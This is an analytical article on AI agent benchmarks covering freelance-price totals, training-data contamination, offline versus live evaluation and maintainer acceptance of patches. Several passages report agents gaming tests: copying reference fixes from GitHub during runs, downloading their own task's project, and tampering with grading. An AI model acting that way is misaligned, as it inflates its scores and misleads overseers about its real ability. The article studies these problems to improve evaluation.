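Prices seem to track human effort fairly well. Brand and Burnham note that the hours freelancers reported for the Remote Labor Index correlate well with what they were paid. But effort for a human is a poor guide to difficulty for an AI. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional, the models' success rate was slightly higher on the longer ones. The models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. A high dollar score therefore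 means that the agent can do work that was expensive to buy, but that work may not have been the hardest in the set for an AI.

The price is also only a rough measure of what the work was worth to the client, who presumably valued it at more than the price or would not have bought it. The quality of the price data varies. Yi and colleagues used Upwork's payment records. Mazeika and colleagues relied on what freelancers told them, and for 33 projects found online they asked the creators what their labour was worth. Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust any prices for inflation, so older projects count for somewhat less than they should.

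### Why the total is not earnings

The subtitle of the SWE-Lancer paper asks whether AI models can "earn $1 million" from freelance software engineering. Mazeika and colleagues describe the $143,991 as the "profit" from completing every project. Each price in these totals is what one client paid one person once. An agent that passes the same task years later earns nothing, and several conditions would have to be met before its score could become income.

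An AI agent would first have to win the job. The freelancers who supplied projects for the Remote Labor Index had completed 89 earlier Upwork jobs on average, and their prices partly reflect that record. A new agent with no reviews might have to charge less or might not be hired at all. That disadvantage may be shrinking. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, profiles, education, job history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the job categories most exposed to language models, and the freelancer's hourly rate became more useful. That would help a newcomer, but mainly one that charged less than the historical price.

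The replay also leaves out most of the dealings between client and freelancer, including requests for revisions, which can help an agent. In UpBench, Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate rose from 39.8% to 51.2% when it could retry some of its failed jobs with an expert's feedback, and GPT-5's rose from 19.6% to 33.5%. Yi and colleagues did not test a second attempt without feedback, so some of this gain may come from having another try. But a real client can also dispute the work or refuse to pay. Sets of old projects rarely include such cases, because researchers select jobs that a human finished successfully.

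Running the agent also costs money, including on the jobs that fail. Manus's $1,720 comes to about $7 for each of the 240 projects it attempted. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a spending limit of $30 per task for the original tests. An agent with Manus's results that spent a third of that limit would have cost more to run than it "earned". For the July tests, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. At a success rate of 15.8% and an average price of about $600, an agent would bring in about $95 per attempt, so it would lose money if it spent the full $150 each time. The Center for AI Safety chose the limits so that most projects would finish below them, so the actual cost was probably lower.

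Mazeika and colleagues do take running costs into account in another measure, which they call "autoflation". For each project, they take the cheapest method that produced acceptable work, human or AI, and calculate how much using these methods would save across the whole set. If the AI failed, they use the human's price and leave out the cost of the failed attempt.

The autoflation formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which matters a great deal when most attempts fail. Suppose an agent costs $150 per attempt and completes 20 out of 100 projects, each of which would cost $600 from a human. Under the formula, the saving is $450 on each of the 20 completed projects, or $9,000, which is 15% of the $60,000 that humans would charge for all 100. A client who tried the agent on all 100 projects would also spend $150 on each of the 80 failures, or $12,000, and would end up $3,000 worse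 off than if they had hired people from the start.

Yi and colleagues use a formula that avoids this:

expected net value = success rate × value of a completed task − cost per attempt

With the same numbers, this is 0.2 × $600 − $150, a loss of $30 per project, or $3,000 over 100 projects. That loss doesn't include the work of identifying the 20 good results. The graders of the Remote Labor Index could compare each result with a professional's finished version, but a client who hires an agent has no such version.

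The historical price would also be unlikely to last if many agents could do the work. "Dollars earned" is calculated as if the client still paid that price, and autoflation as if the client paid only the agent's running cost. For a $600 project completed by an agent that costs $50 to run, the first measure gives $600 earned and the second gives a saving of $550. If only one company had such an agent, it might charge close to $600, but if many companies offered equally good ones, competition would push the price towards $50.

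There are already some signs of this pressure. In PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, a survey from September 2026, 28.7% of digital freelancers said clients had asked them to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. The survey covered only 144 digital freelancers in the United States, according to PYMNTS's *Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay* (2026). Of those surveyed, 45% had more work than a year earlier, 15% had less, and 36.6% had been asked to fix or finish something an AI had made. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets for projects that involve AI. Prices may therefore fall for work agents can do alone and rise for work that combines AI with human skill. A benchmark's old prices would then be too high for the first kind of work and too low for the second. Finding out what an agent can actually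 earn requires letting it compete for real money.

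## How much of a replay score comes from having seen the answer?

An AI system that has seen the reference fix may pass a replay without working anything out, and its score then overstates how well it would do on an unsolved problem.

### Three routes to the answer

The solution can reach the system through its training data, because companies train language models on large amounts of public code, including the popular projects that benchmarks draw on. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found over 85% of their source projects in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training. More than half of the reference fixes were still in the projects' code. If a developer trains a model on a recent copy of a project that still contains the fix, the training data includes the solution even if the developer excluded the benchmark itself.

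An agent can also look up the solution during the test. With network access, it can download the current version of the project or open the pull request that fixed the bug.

Sometimes the task's files contain the solution. Even after evaluators restore the old code, Git, the program that records a project's history, may still hold the later commits. Dan and colleagues note that this happened in SWE-bench and again in SWE-Bench Pro. The task description can also contain the answer, because people who report a bug sometimes suggest a fix. Aleithan and colleagues found the solution in the issue text or comments for 32.67% of the successful patches they screened, according to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026).

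A developer working on the real issue would also read those suggestions, so they make the task easier without making it unrealistic. Access to future commits does make the task unrealistic, because no developer has it.

### What OpenAI's models and their rivals could recite

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2 and that the code it was given might be older. It added the parameter on the grounds that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

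OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes, which list the changes in each version. GPT-5.2 could therefore have learned about `edit_only` without seeing the fix or the benchmark. Any programmer who has used Django 4.1 might know about it too, so this kind of exposure is hard to separate from ordinary knowledge of the library.

The case also shows how contamination and over-strict tests make each other worse, because a solution from an agent that remembers the name `edit_only` can pass while an equally good solution without that name fails. OpenAI's audit found 82 of the 500 tasks flawed. If passing those tasks required knowing some unstated detail, a system that had not seen the answers would score at most 83.6% without lucky guesses, even if it wrote a correct patch every time. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

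Contamination can also hide unfairly strict tests. OpenAI audited only tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently, so if o3 passed an unfair test because it remembered the missing name, the reviewers never saw that task.

To find out how widespread the exposure was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, reference fix and tests, and it could use up to 15 turns to draw out details, changing its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away, and OpenAI's researchers then manually reviewed the examples they published.

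Those examples differ in how much they prove:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break. It produced details of the description and the reference fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. It could hardly have inferred these from an ID.
- GPT-5.2's Django fix, written from a task ID and a snippet of the description, was not quite the exact copy that OpenAI calls it. The model wrote the two lines that the reference fix adds but put them too early in the function, before the code that looks for a username under a custom field name. Applied as written, the patch would turn away users who log in that way.
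- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix in Astropy, an astronomy library, had changed, and quoted a comment and the code below it word for word. The fix deleted those lines. They are therefore in the old code that every agent receives at the start of the task, and the question had already said what kind of behaviour the fix removed.

The examples are good evidence that all three models had seen material from the benchmark's projects, and in Gemini's case the fix itself. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recite, or how often the models solved those tasks compared with other tasks.

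Even when a model recites the answer perfectly, that doesn't show how many points the exposure added. As Singh (2026) points out in *LeakScale*, the model might have solved the task anyway. A detail that emerges after 15 turns of questioning may also play no part when the model is editing code. Some apparent recall is good guessing. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a 2025 experiment in which models gave the right file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time for files from outside it.

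Even a patch that looks nothing like the reference fix may rely on the model's memory of it. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compares agents' passing patches with the reference fixes in its own benchmark and finds little similarity, which makes word-for-word copying unlikely. But an agent could remember one parameter name, as in django-14725, and write everything else itself.

### Copying during the test

Lookup is easier to measure than memory because evaluators can block it. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model with network access had copied reference solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

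The other 114 are about 16% of the 731 tasks. Some may have failed by chance, since an agent that solves a task once can fail it the next time. The 237 show that the model often copied a solution when it could have passed without doing so. Blocking GitHub doesn't reveal whether it solved those tasks by working them out or by remembering solutions from training.

A separate repair called SWE-Bench Pro Verified gives a better indication of the role of chance because its results include changes in both directions. Dan and colleagues report that after the leaks were blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Chance alone would have produced roughly equal numbers of each. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, the net loss of 171 passes lowered the model's score by 23 percentage points.

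Some models rely on lookup less. On the repaired benchmark with network access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25. A leaderboard that allows network access therefore partly ranks systems by how readily they search for the fix.

### How many points does memory add?

One way to estimate the effect of training data is to give the same models older and newer tasks. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, built a system that automatically collects recent issues from GitHub. They ran seven open models, all released in 2024 or early 2025, on SWE-bench Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025. All seven did worse on the newer tasks. These are the results for the five strongest:

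| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Tasks from March–April 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

The 18-point gap for the newer DeepSeek model is too large to attribute to contamination alone. The newer tasks went through only automatic checks, without the human screening used for SWE-bench Verified. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may be impossible to solve from the description.

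Comparing the two DeepSeek versions largely avoids this problem, because both were tested on the same new tasks. The March version scored 4.5 points higher than the December version on SWE-bench Verified but no higher on the newer tasks, so some of the improvement may have come from exposure to the old benchmark. However, this is only one pair of models, and scores on the newer tasks varied by a point or more between runs.

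Another method keeps the old tasks but disguises them. Chen, Yang and colleagues' *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reworded the descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. The software's behavior and the bug stayed the same. Scores fell by 6.0 points for DeepSeek-v4-Flash (from 72.8% to 66.8%), 8.4 for GPT-5.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points, but that figure covers only 300 tasks, which Chen and colleagues picked because those tasks showed the strongest signs of leakage.

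Renaming caused most of the drop in performance. In one Django task, an agent that saw the original names searched for the right term, found the faulty code quickly, and finished in 37 actions. With the names changed, it took 217 actions to reach the same patch.

Disguising names could also lower scores by making code harder to understand, even for a model that hadn't seen the answer. Renaming a class from `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`, for example, removes a hint that it deals with database queries. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model scored 17.27% with and without the disguise. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the model solved only about 19 of those tasks, and a loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks. The number of actions the model took is stronger evidence.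 The disguise increased it by 76% on the old benchmark and by 8% on the new tasks.

Rewording the descriptions hardly changed the scores, which suggests that the models relied more on knowing the projects than on recognising the benchmark's text. Some of the lost points may therefore reflect familiarity with Django or SymPy rather than memory of particular fixes.

Wu and colleagues tried to remove the tasks whose fixes a model may have seen in training. They first tested whether the model could complete rare snippets from a project, as evidence that it had trained on that project. Then they checked whether the reference fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. If both were true, they removed the task as contaminated. For the leading models, this left at most 174 of the 500 tasks, and the scores of the top ten submissions fell by 5.2% to 11.8% of their original value.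 The best submission's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%.

Part of that fall comes from a change in the mix of tasks. Tasks that take a person one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of the 174. Reweighting the results to the original mix of difficulties cuts the best submission's loss from 4.1 points to about 1.2. For the submission with the largest loss, reweighting cuts the loss from 8.3 points to about 5.3.

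Wu and colleagues also make an error in the other direction, because they count a task as clean if the project has since rewritten or removed the fix. A model could still have seen the fix in an older release, a copy of the project or the release notes, so the real effect could be larger than their method can detect.

They also found that the relative loss shrank from 42.5% for 2023 models to 5.2% for 2025 models, and took this to mean that newer models generalise better. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's view that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflects exposure, but both could be right. A strong model can solve most tasks without remembering the answers, so memory adds little to its total score. But many of the few tasks it still fails have unstated requirements, and memory helps most with those. Exposure could then account for a small part of the score but a large part of the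 latest improvement.

Experiments can show whether seeing the answers raises scores. Singh wrote 2,048 groups of small programming tasks, each with four possible values to choose from, and kept a private record of which value was correct. A model that had not seen the record could only guess. Singh further trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared them on the same task. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 points, depending on the model and the programming language, and the gain persisted when Singh reworded the tasks.

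The training data repeated every record 32 times in each of two formats, and a model that used every answer would have gained about 75 points. So even heavy exposure can leave most results unchanged. The gains depend on how strongly Singh applied the extra training, so subtracting them from a SWE-bench score would not be valid. For recent models on SWE-bench Verified, the studies by Wu and Chen are consistent with memory adding roughly one to ten points, with ordinary familiarity accounting for part of the upper end.

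### What the remedies leave open

Evaluators can cut off the agent's network access and remove Git history from after the original issue. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports both precautions in *SWE-bench Verified*, its description of how it runs the benchmark. Dan and colleagues let the agent reach only the server that runs the model. This is safer than blocking a list of known sites, because the list can miss other copies of the fix. Some agents have also tampered with the grading, so Dan and colleagues grade each patch in a fresh copy of the environment.

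None of this removes what a model learned in training, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge. A closed network also blocks access to the documentation and search engines a developer would normally use, which makes the test less like the job.

Developers can leave out tasks that a model seems to have memorised. Anthropic did this in its results for Claude Opus 4.7, according to *SWE Atlas*. The corrected score depends on how well the screening works, and removing tasks can change the difficulty of the set, as it did for Wu and colleagues. OpenAI recommends putting benchmarks behind passwords and marking them with canary strings, unique pieces of text that let developers filter a file out of their training data. Both measures protect the benchmark's own files but not the public project where the fix first appeared.

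With newer tasks, the model is less likely to have seen the answers in training, at least until the next model's training data includes them, so some benchmarks keep adding new tasks. But newer tasks don't prevent an agent from looking up the answers. An agent with network access can still download a fix merged last week, even though the fix is too recent for the model to have trained on.

Private tasks can close all three routes. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked experienced engineers to write 100 new tasks for projects they knew, nearly all of them public, and to solve the tasks without publishing the solutions. The project versions are recent (median date 4 September 2026), and 76 of the tasks remain private. But testing a commercial model requires sending the task descriptions to a company's servers, so keeping them secret afterwards depends partly on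 that company.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on these tasks, while Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. The difference does not show contamination, because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that current models found hard and gave partial credit. Private tasks also lose the main advantage of replay, because nobody submitted these changes to the projects. No maintainer has accepted even the reference solution, so the task author sets the standard for a good patch.

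### Does live submission avoid the problem?

An open issue normally has no merged fix, but someone may have fixed the bug in a fork (a separate copy of the project) without sending the change back. A duplicate report may contain a working patch, or a related project may have fixed the same bug in code the two projects share.

Work by Wu and colleagues suggests that this is a real possibility. They tested their method on projects created after the training data ended, which the models could not have seen. The method still flagged some of them, and 90.3% of the false alarms at this stage came mainly from new projects that had reused older code. A bug in reused code may already have a fix in the project the code came from. They also found that old forks and releases can preserve fixes that the main project no longer contains. But these results come from benchmarks of bugs that somebody had already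 fixed, so they don't show how often an open issue already has a solution elsewhere.

An evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by searching forks, duplicate reports and related projects before the agent starts, and by recording which pages the agent visits. These steps won't find everything a model saw in training.

How much it matters that an agent found an existing fix depends on what the live result is supposed to measure. An agent that finds a good patch in a fork and adapts it properly, with credit and a compatible licence, has done something useful for maintainers who want the bug fixed. The merge is still a real decision about the agent's submission, but it is weaker evidence that the agent could have solved the problem alone.

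Live submission doesn't remove an agent's familiarity with a project, and for some purposes it shouldn't. An agent that knows Django's file names and conventions from training will have the same advantage on new Django issues, but not in a company's private code. A high merge rate in famous open-source projects could therefore still overstate how useful the agent would be to that company.

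## When can a past outcome say what would have happened to the AI's work?

SymPy's records show that its maintainers merged a human contributor's fix for the missing root. An evaluator who gives the AI the same issue wants to know whether the maintainers would have merged the AI's patch.

### Two outcomes, one of them observed

Statisticians describe this problem using potential outcomes, an approach Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended. An issue has one potential outcome for each patch somebody might have submitted. Let Y(human) be the result of submitting the contributor's fix and Y(AI) the result of submitting the AI's patch instead, with 1 for a merge and 0 for anything else. For the SymPy issue, Y(human) = 1. Nobody observed Y(AI), and nobody can now, because the project has already fixed the bug.

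Live submission, by contrast, reveals Y(AI) but not Y(human), so a merge rate of 60% doesn't show whether a person would have done better on the same issues.

Drug trials have the same difficulty, since no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. But the drug is assigned at random, so the two groups are alike on average and researchers can compare their results. Companies that run recommender systems, which choose the stories or products a user sees, can apply the same idea to old records.

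### Replaying a log of random choices

*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) studies Yahoo's front page, which highlighted one news story for each visitor from a pool of about 20. The log recorded some facts about the visitor, the story shown and whether the visitor clicked on it, but it could not record whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different story.

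Li and colleagues wanted to test new selection algorithms without trying them on real visitors. For a small share of the traffic, Yahoo picked the highlighted story at random, and they used the log of those visits as follows:

1. Take the next visit and give the new algorithm the facts about the visitor.
2. See which story the algorithm picks.
3. If it picks the story that the visitor actually saw, keep the visit, record whether there was a click and let the algorithm learn from the result.
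4. If it picks any other story, discard the visit.
5. At the end, divide the number of clicks by the number of visits kept.

Suppose the log has 1,000 visits and Yahoo chose among four stories with equal probability. Any algorithm's picks will match the logged stories about a quarter of the time, which leaves about 250 usable visits. If 20 of those visitors clicked, the estimated click rate is 8%, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The estimate ignores the other 750 visits, even if many of those visitors clicked.

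The random choice did not depend on who was visiting, so the 250 visits are a fair sample of all 1,000. If Yahoo had instead shown a football story mainly to football fans, an algorithm that showed the story to everyone would match the log mainly on visits by fans, and its estimated click rate would be far too high.

Li and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct on average if visits are independent and conditions stay the same. They also tested it on a selection rule that Yahoo used for some visitors for ten days in November 2009, replaying the same rule on about 40 million events from the random traffic. The replayed click rates were very close to the live ones, both for individual stories and for each day.

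Conditions rarely stay the same for news, though. A story stays active for a few hours to two days, and its click rate falls throughout, according to *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014). With 20 stories, the replay discards about 19 out of 20 visits, so an algorithm has far less data to learn from before each story expires. The paper suggests this is probably why an algorithm that ignored all differences between visitors won a contest scored by replay on Yahoo data.

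### When the choices were not equally likely

Most companies are reluctant to show their users random choices. A more general method, inverse-probability weighting, works with any system that chooses partly by chance, provided the log records the probabilities:

estimated payoff = average over all logged events of [payoff × (probability that the new system makes the logged choice ÷ probability that the old system made it)]

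In the example with four stories, a visit where the choices match gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, and every other visit gets zero. The estimate is 20 × 4 ÷ 1,000, which is again 8%. If the old system had shown a story to only 1% of visitors and the new one would show it to all of them, each visit where the old system showed it would count 100 times.

The method requires that the old system had some chance of making every choice the new one might make. If it had no chance of making a particular choice, the log contains no evidence about that choice, and weighting can't make up for the gap. Very small chances are also a problem, because the estimate then depends on a few events with very large weights.

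*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem at the advertising company Criteo, whose system chooses a ranked list of products instead of a single story. There are about 9 billion ways to pick and order five products out of 100, so any particular list is very unlikely to appear in the log. The usual remedy is to cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but ignores part of the payoff from the choices the new system favours most. In one test, detecting a 1% improvement required a cap below 100 to keep the noise small enough, but above 10²³ to guarantee that the bias was small enough.

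### Why the method fails for patches

There are far more possible patches than product lists, and the record of an issue usually contains the outcome of only one or a few. The contributor also didn't choose that patch at random, so there is no probability to divide by. An AI might independently write the same patch if the fix is only a line or two, but an exact match on a longer fix probably means the model had seen the answer. Bug bounty reports have the same problem, since two researchers will almost never submit the same evidence in the same words.

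The evaluator therefore needs something to predict the missing outcome, such as hidden tests or an expert judge. Evaluating recommender systems sometimes requires this too. In voice shopping, the log shows only how a customer responded to the top offer. Amazon's *External evaluation of ranking models under extreme position-bias* uses a model to predict purchases under a different ranking. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) has a language model judge which of two lists a user would prefer, based on the user's past choices. The paper presents this as a way to choose candidates for live tests, not as a replacement for them.

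When some logged choices match the new system's, researchers can also use them to correct the predictor. The "doubly robust" method that Gilotte and colleagues describe starts with the predicted payoff of the new system's choices. It then corrects for the predictions' average error on the logged events, weighted as before. If the predictions were 2 points too high on the matching events, the method subtracts 2 points.

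SWE-bench has no past outcomes for patches that match the AI's, so any errors in the hidden tests remain in the score. Correcting them would require real decisions about a sample of the AI's own patches. METR came close to this by having maintainers review AI patches that had passed the tests.

### What determines the outcome

How much the evaluator has to predict depends on how the outcome came about.

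Sometimes the AI's work has no effect on the outcome. Suppose an AI predicts which new pull requests a project will merge. If the maintainers never see the predictions, they will make the same decisions whatever the AI predicts, so the record shows exactly which predictions were right and the evaluator doesn't have to guess at a missing outcome. The AI may still have seen the decisions in training.

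In other cases the work affects the outcome, but only through properties that someone can check. For example, SymPy's `nthroot_mod` should return every whole number below p that satisfies an equation. For a small p, a program can try all these numbers and compare the ones that satisfy the equation with the function's output. This check relies on the mathematical definition rather than the reference fix, so it treats every patch alike, however the code is written, and would work even if nobody had ever fixed the bug.

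The outcome is hardest to predict when people, competitors or prices respond to the submission, because the record shows only how they responded to what was submitted at the time. A maintainer might ask the AI to change its patch, and the result would then depend on how the AI handled a request that isn't in the record. A freelance client might use the AI's low bid to get a better price from someone else. In financial markets, a large order can move the price.

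Yahoo's visitors also responded to what they saw, but the random traffic contained a fair sample of their responses to each story, and one visitor's click had little effect on the next visitor's. No project keeps a comparable sample of its maintainers' responses to randomly chosen patches.

We can check by arithmetic whether the AI's SymPy patch returns the missing root, but it is harder to tell whether the project would merge it, because that also depends on the reviewers. A replay score is therefore better evidence that a patch works than that a project would accept it.

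### How often offline rankings agree with live experiments

Companies that run recommender systems can compare their offline scores with the results of A/B tests, which randomly split users between two systems and measure what each group does. *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the field, reports that researchers often find weak or no correlation between offline scores and A/B test results. Companies still use offline scores to decide what to test live, because live tests are slow and can expose customers to untested changes.

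Amazon found much better agreement between offline and online results in product search. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models by merging each pair's results into a single list for real shoppers and measuring which model led to more purchases. Offline measures based on recorded purchases gave the better model the higher score in 90% to 94% of the pairs, and in up to 97% of those with a statistically significant difference.

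Other offline measures in the same study used each product's estimated probability of purchase, adjusted for its position on the page. These identified the better model in only 62% to 75% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Yet they were generally at least as good at finding statistically significant differences between models. An evaluation can therefore give clear and consistent results and still rank the worse system higher fairly often.

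The high agreement at Amazon may be partly because the best offline measures and the live test both counted purchases. Pinterest, where users collect images, got mixed results when it looked back at several past changes to its rankings. Its offline scores predicted clicks in live tests very well, but they less reliably predicted how often users saved an image, which was the main result Pinterest wanted to improve, according to *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017).

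*Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (2014) reports that recommending the most popular stories on the Swiss news site was the best strategy on old data and the worst in live use. One plausible explanation is that readers would have found the popular stories anyway. A recommender that predicts what people will read does well on a log of what they read, but the site gains little if they would have read those stories without the recommendation.

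An offline score can also omit side effects. The travel site Booking.com found that a better-performing model did not necessarily bring in more business, according to *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of a paper by the company. One reason was that old and new models often agree, so few customers notice a change. Booking.com also found that slowing its site down by about 30% reduced conversions (visits that end in a booking) by around 0.5%. A more accurate but slower model could lose some of its advantage that way, and a test on old data would not normally reveal the loss.

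Criteo's results show how much depends on the treatment of missing outcomes. Gilotte and colleagues compared four versions of the weighting method with the results of 39 A/B tests:

| Treatment of the payoff lost to capping | Correlation with live results | Real improvements missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ignore it | −0.15 ± 0.35 | 64% |
| Assume it resembles the rest overall | 0.24 ± 0.18 | 33% |
| Assume it resembles the rest within groups of similar cases | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 28% |
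| Assume it resembles the rest for each individual case | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 16% |

All four versions used the same kind of log and differed only in their assumption about the missing part. Even with the best version, only 56% of the predicted improvements were real. Gilotte and colleagues argue that missing a real improvement is worse than testing a bad idea, because a bad idea wastes only the time of one live test, while a company may never try an improvement it has wrongly rejected.

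Agreement can also weaken as systems improve or change their users' behaviour. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) tested 11 recommenders in six simulated environments where earlier recommendations affected what users did later. Offline and online performance were correlated, but further offline gains brought smaller and smaller online gains. The simulations leave out much of real people's behaviour, so they are better evidence that this can happen than of how large the effect is.

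No offline design seems to work best everywhere. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) compared rankings based on sparse logs with rankings based on much fuller user feedback, and found that their agreement varied with the dataset and the kind of feedback. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) used a large live experiment at the German retailer OTTO to test which offline measures tracked clicks, purchases after a click and units sold. A company has to run a similar experiment on its own system before it can rely on an offline score.

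Konishi (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, shows that choosing between two algorithms with a live A/B test can lead to the wrong choice more often than comparing them offline. The two groups in an A/B test contain different users, so one algorithm may score higher because of the users it happened to get. Offline, both algorithms are scored on the same data, so their scores share much of their random error, and the shared part cancels when they are compared. Suppose each score has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 4.2 points, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 1.9.

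Two AI systems that attempt the same 500 SWE-bench tasks share some of their luck in this way. A replay may therefore rank them more reliably than a small live trial on different issues, even if it scores both systems too high. But shared tasks don't help if the hidden tests are more likely to miss one system's mistakes than the other's.

### Which issues become tasks

Even if the hidden tests predicted every merge perfectly, the score would apply only to the kind of issue in the benchmark. Jimenez and colleagues used only merged fixes that came with tests, and about 2.5% of the pull requests they collected became tasks. *SWE-rebench V2*, a much larger collection, started with 29.5 million pull requests, 8.6 million of them with tests, and ended with 41,349 working tasks from issues, or 0.14% of the initial pull requests. Much of this filtering is for practical reasons, such as whether the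 old code still runs, but the remaining tasks are not a random sample of software problems.

A project's open issues include bugs that nobody can reproduce, requests that the maintainers don't want and problems that somebody has already fixed. An agent can score well on a benchmark of merged fixes without being able to recognise any of these, because every task requires a code change.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested one of the missing cases. They applied the reference fix to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then gave agents the original issues. The right response was to leave the program's code alone, though agents could still edit tests and documentation. The agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Some may have been harmless, but a maintainer would still have to review them. The problem could be common, since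 they cite an earlier finding that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of bug reports.

Ordinary benchmark scores hardly reflected this weakness. When instructed to edit the code, GPT-5.4 mini solved 69.0% of the normal tasks but correctly left only 36.5% of the already-fixed ones alone. When instructed to reproduce the bug first and stop if there was nothing to fix, it solved 65.5% of the normal tasks and left 88.5% of the already-fixed ones alone. The difference on the normal tasks is within the margin of error, so an evaluator who looked only at those tasks might well choose the instructions that cause many more unnecessary changes.

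But the cautious instructions also made GPT-5.4 mini skip needed fixes more often. Gloaguen and colleagues also gave the agents 150 tasks where an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug properly. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code unchanged in 77.3% of these tasks with the issue text alone and in 93.6% with the cautious instructions.

In a hypothetical project with 100 open issues, 40 resemble benchmark tasks, and the agent solves 80% of them. Another 30 are already fixed, and it leaves 60% of those alone. The other 30 are irreproducible bugs and unwanted requests, and it handles 20% of them properly. Its overall success rate is 32 + 18 + 6 = 56%, but its benchmark score would be 80% because the benchmark includes only issues like the first 40.

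Reweighting can correct only part of this. More than half of SWE-bench's tasks come from two of its 12 projects, according to *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025), and an evaluator could give those tasks less weight. But issues that nobody fixed could not become tasks, so the benchmark contains none to reweight. Inverse-probability weighting likewise can't correct for cases that had no chance of being included.

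Selection can also make an agent look worse than it is, because the filters remove easy changes that projects merged without tests, such as corrected error messages, and the agent might do very well on those. Live submission also has a selection problem if the operator chooses which issues the AI attempts, because the merge rate then applies only to those issues. To estimate how an agent would do on open issues in general, an evaluator would have to draw them at random from the project's list and give credit when the agent rightly submits nothing.

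## Would maintainers accept the patches that pass the tests?

The most direct way to find out whether maintainers would accept an AI's patches is to show them the patches and ask. Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR did this in their March 2026 study, which is still the best evidence on how much a SWE-bench score overstates the number of patches that projects would accept.

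### Comparing the tests with the maintainers

Two of the four maintainers work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR took attempts at those tasks from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

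The maintainers reviewed the patches that had passed the hidden tests, and METR counted the patches that had failed as rejected. To check this assumption, METR also showed maintainers 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. They would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues. But the 31 patches were not a random sample, and 27 issues are too few to rule out an acceptance rate several times higher.

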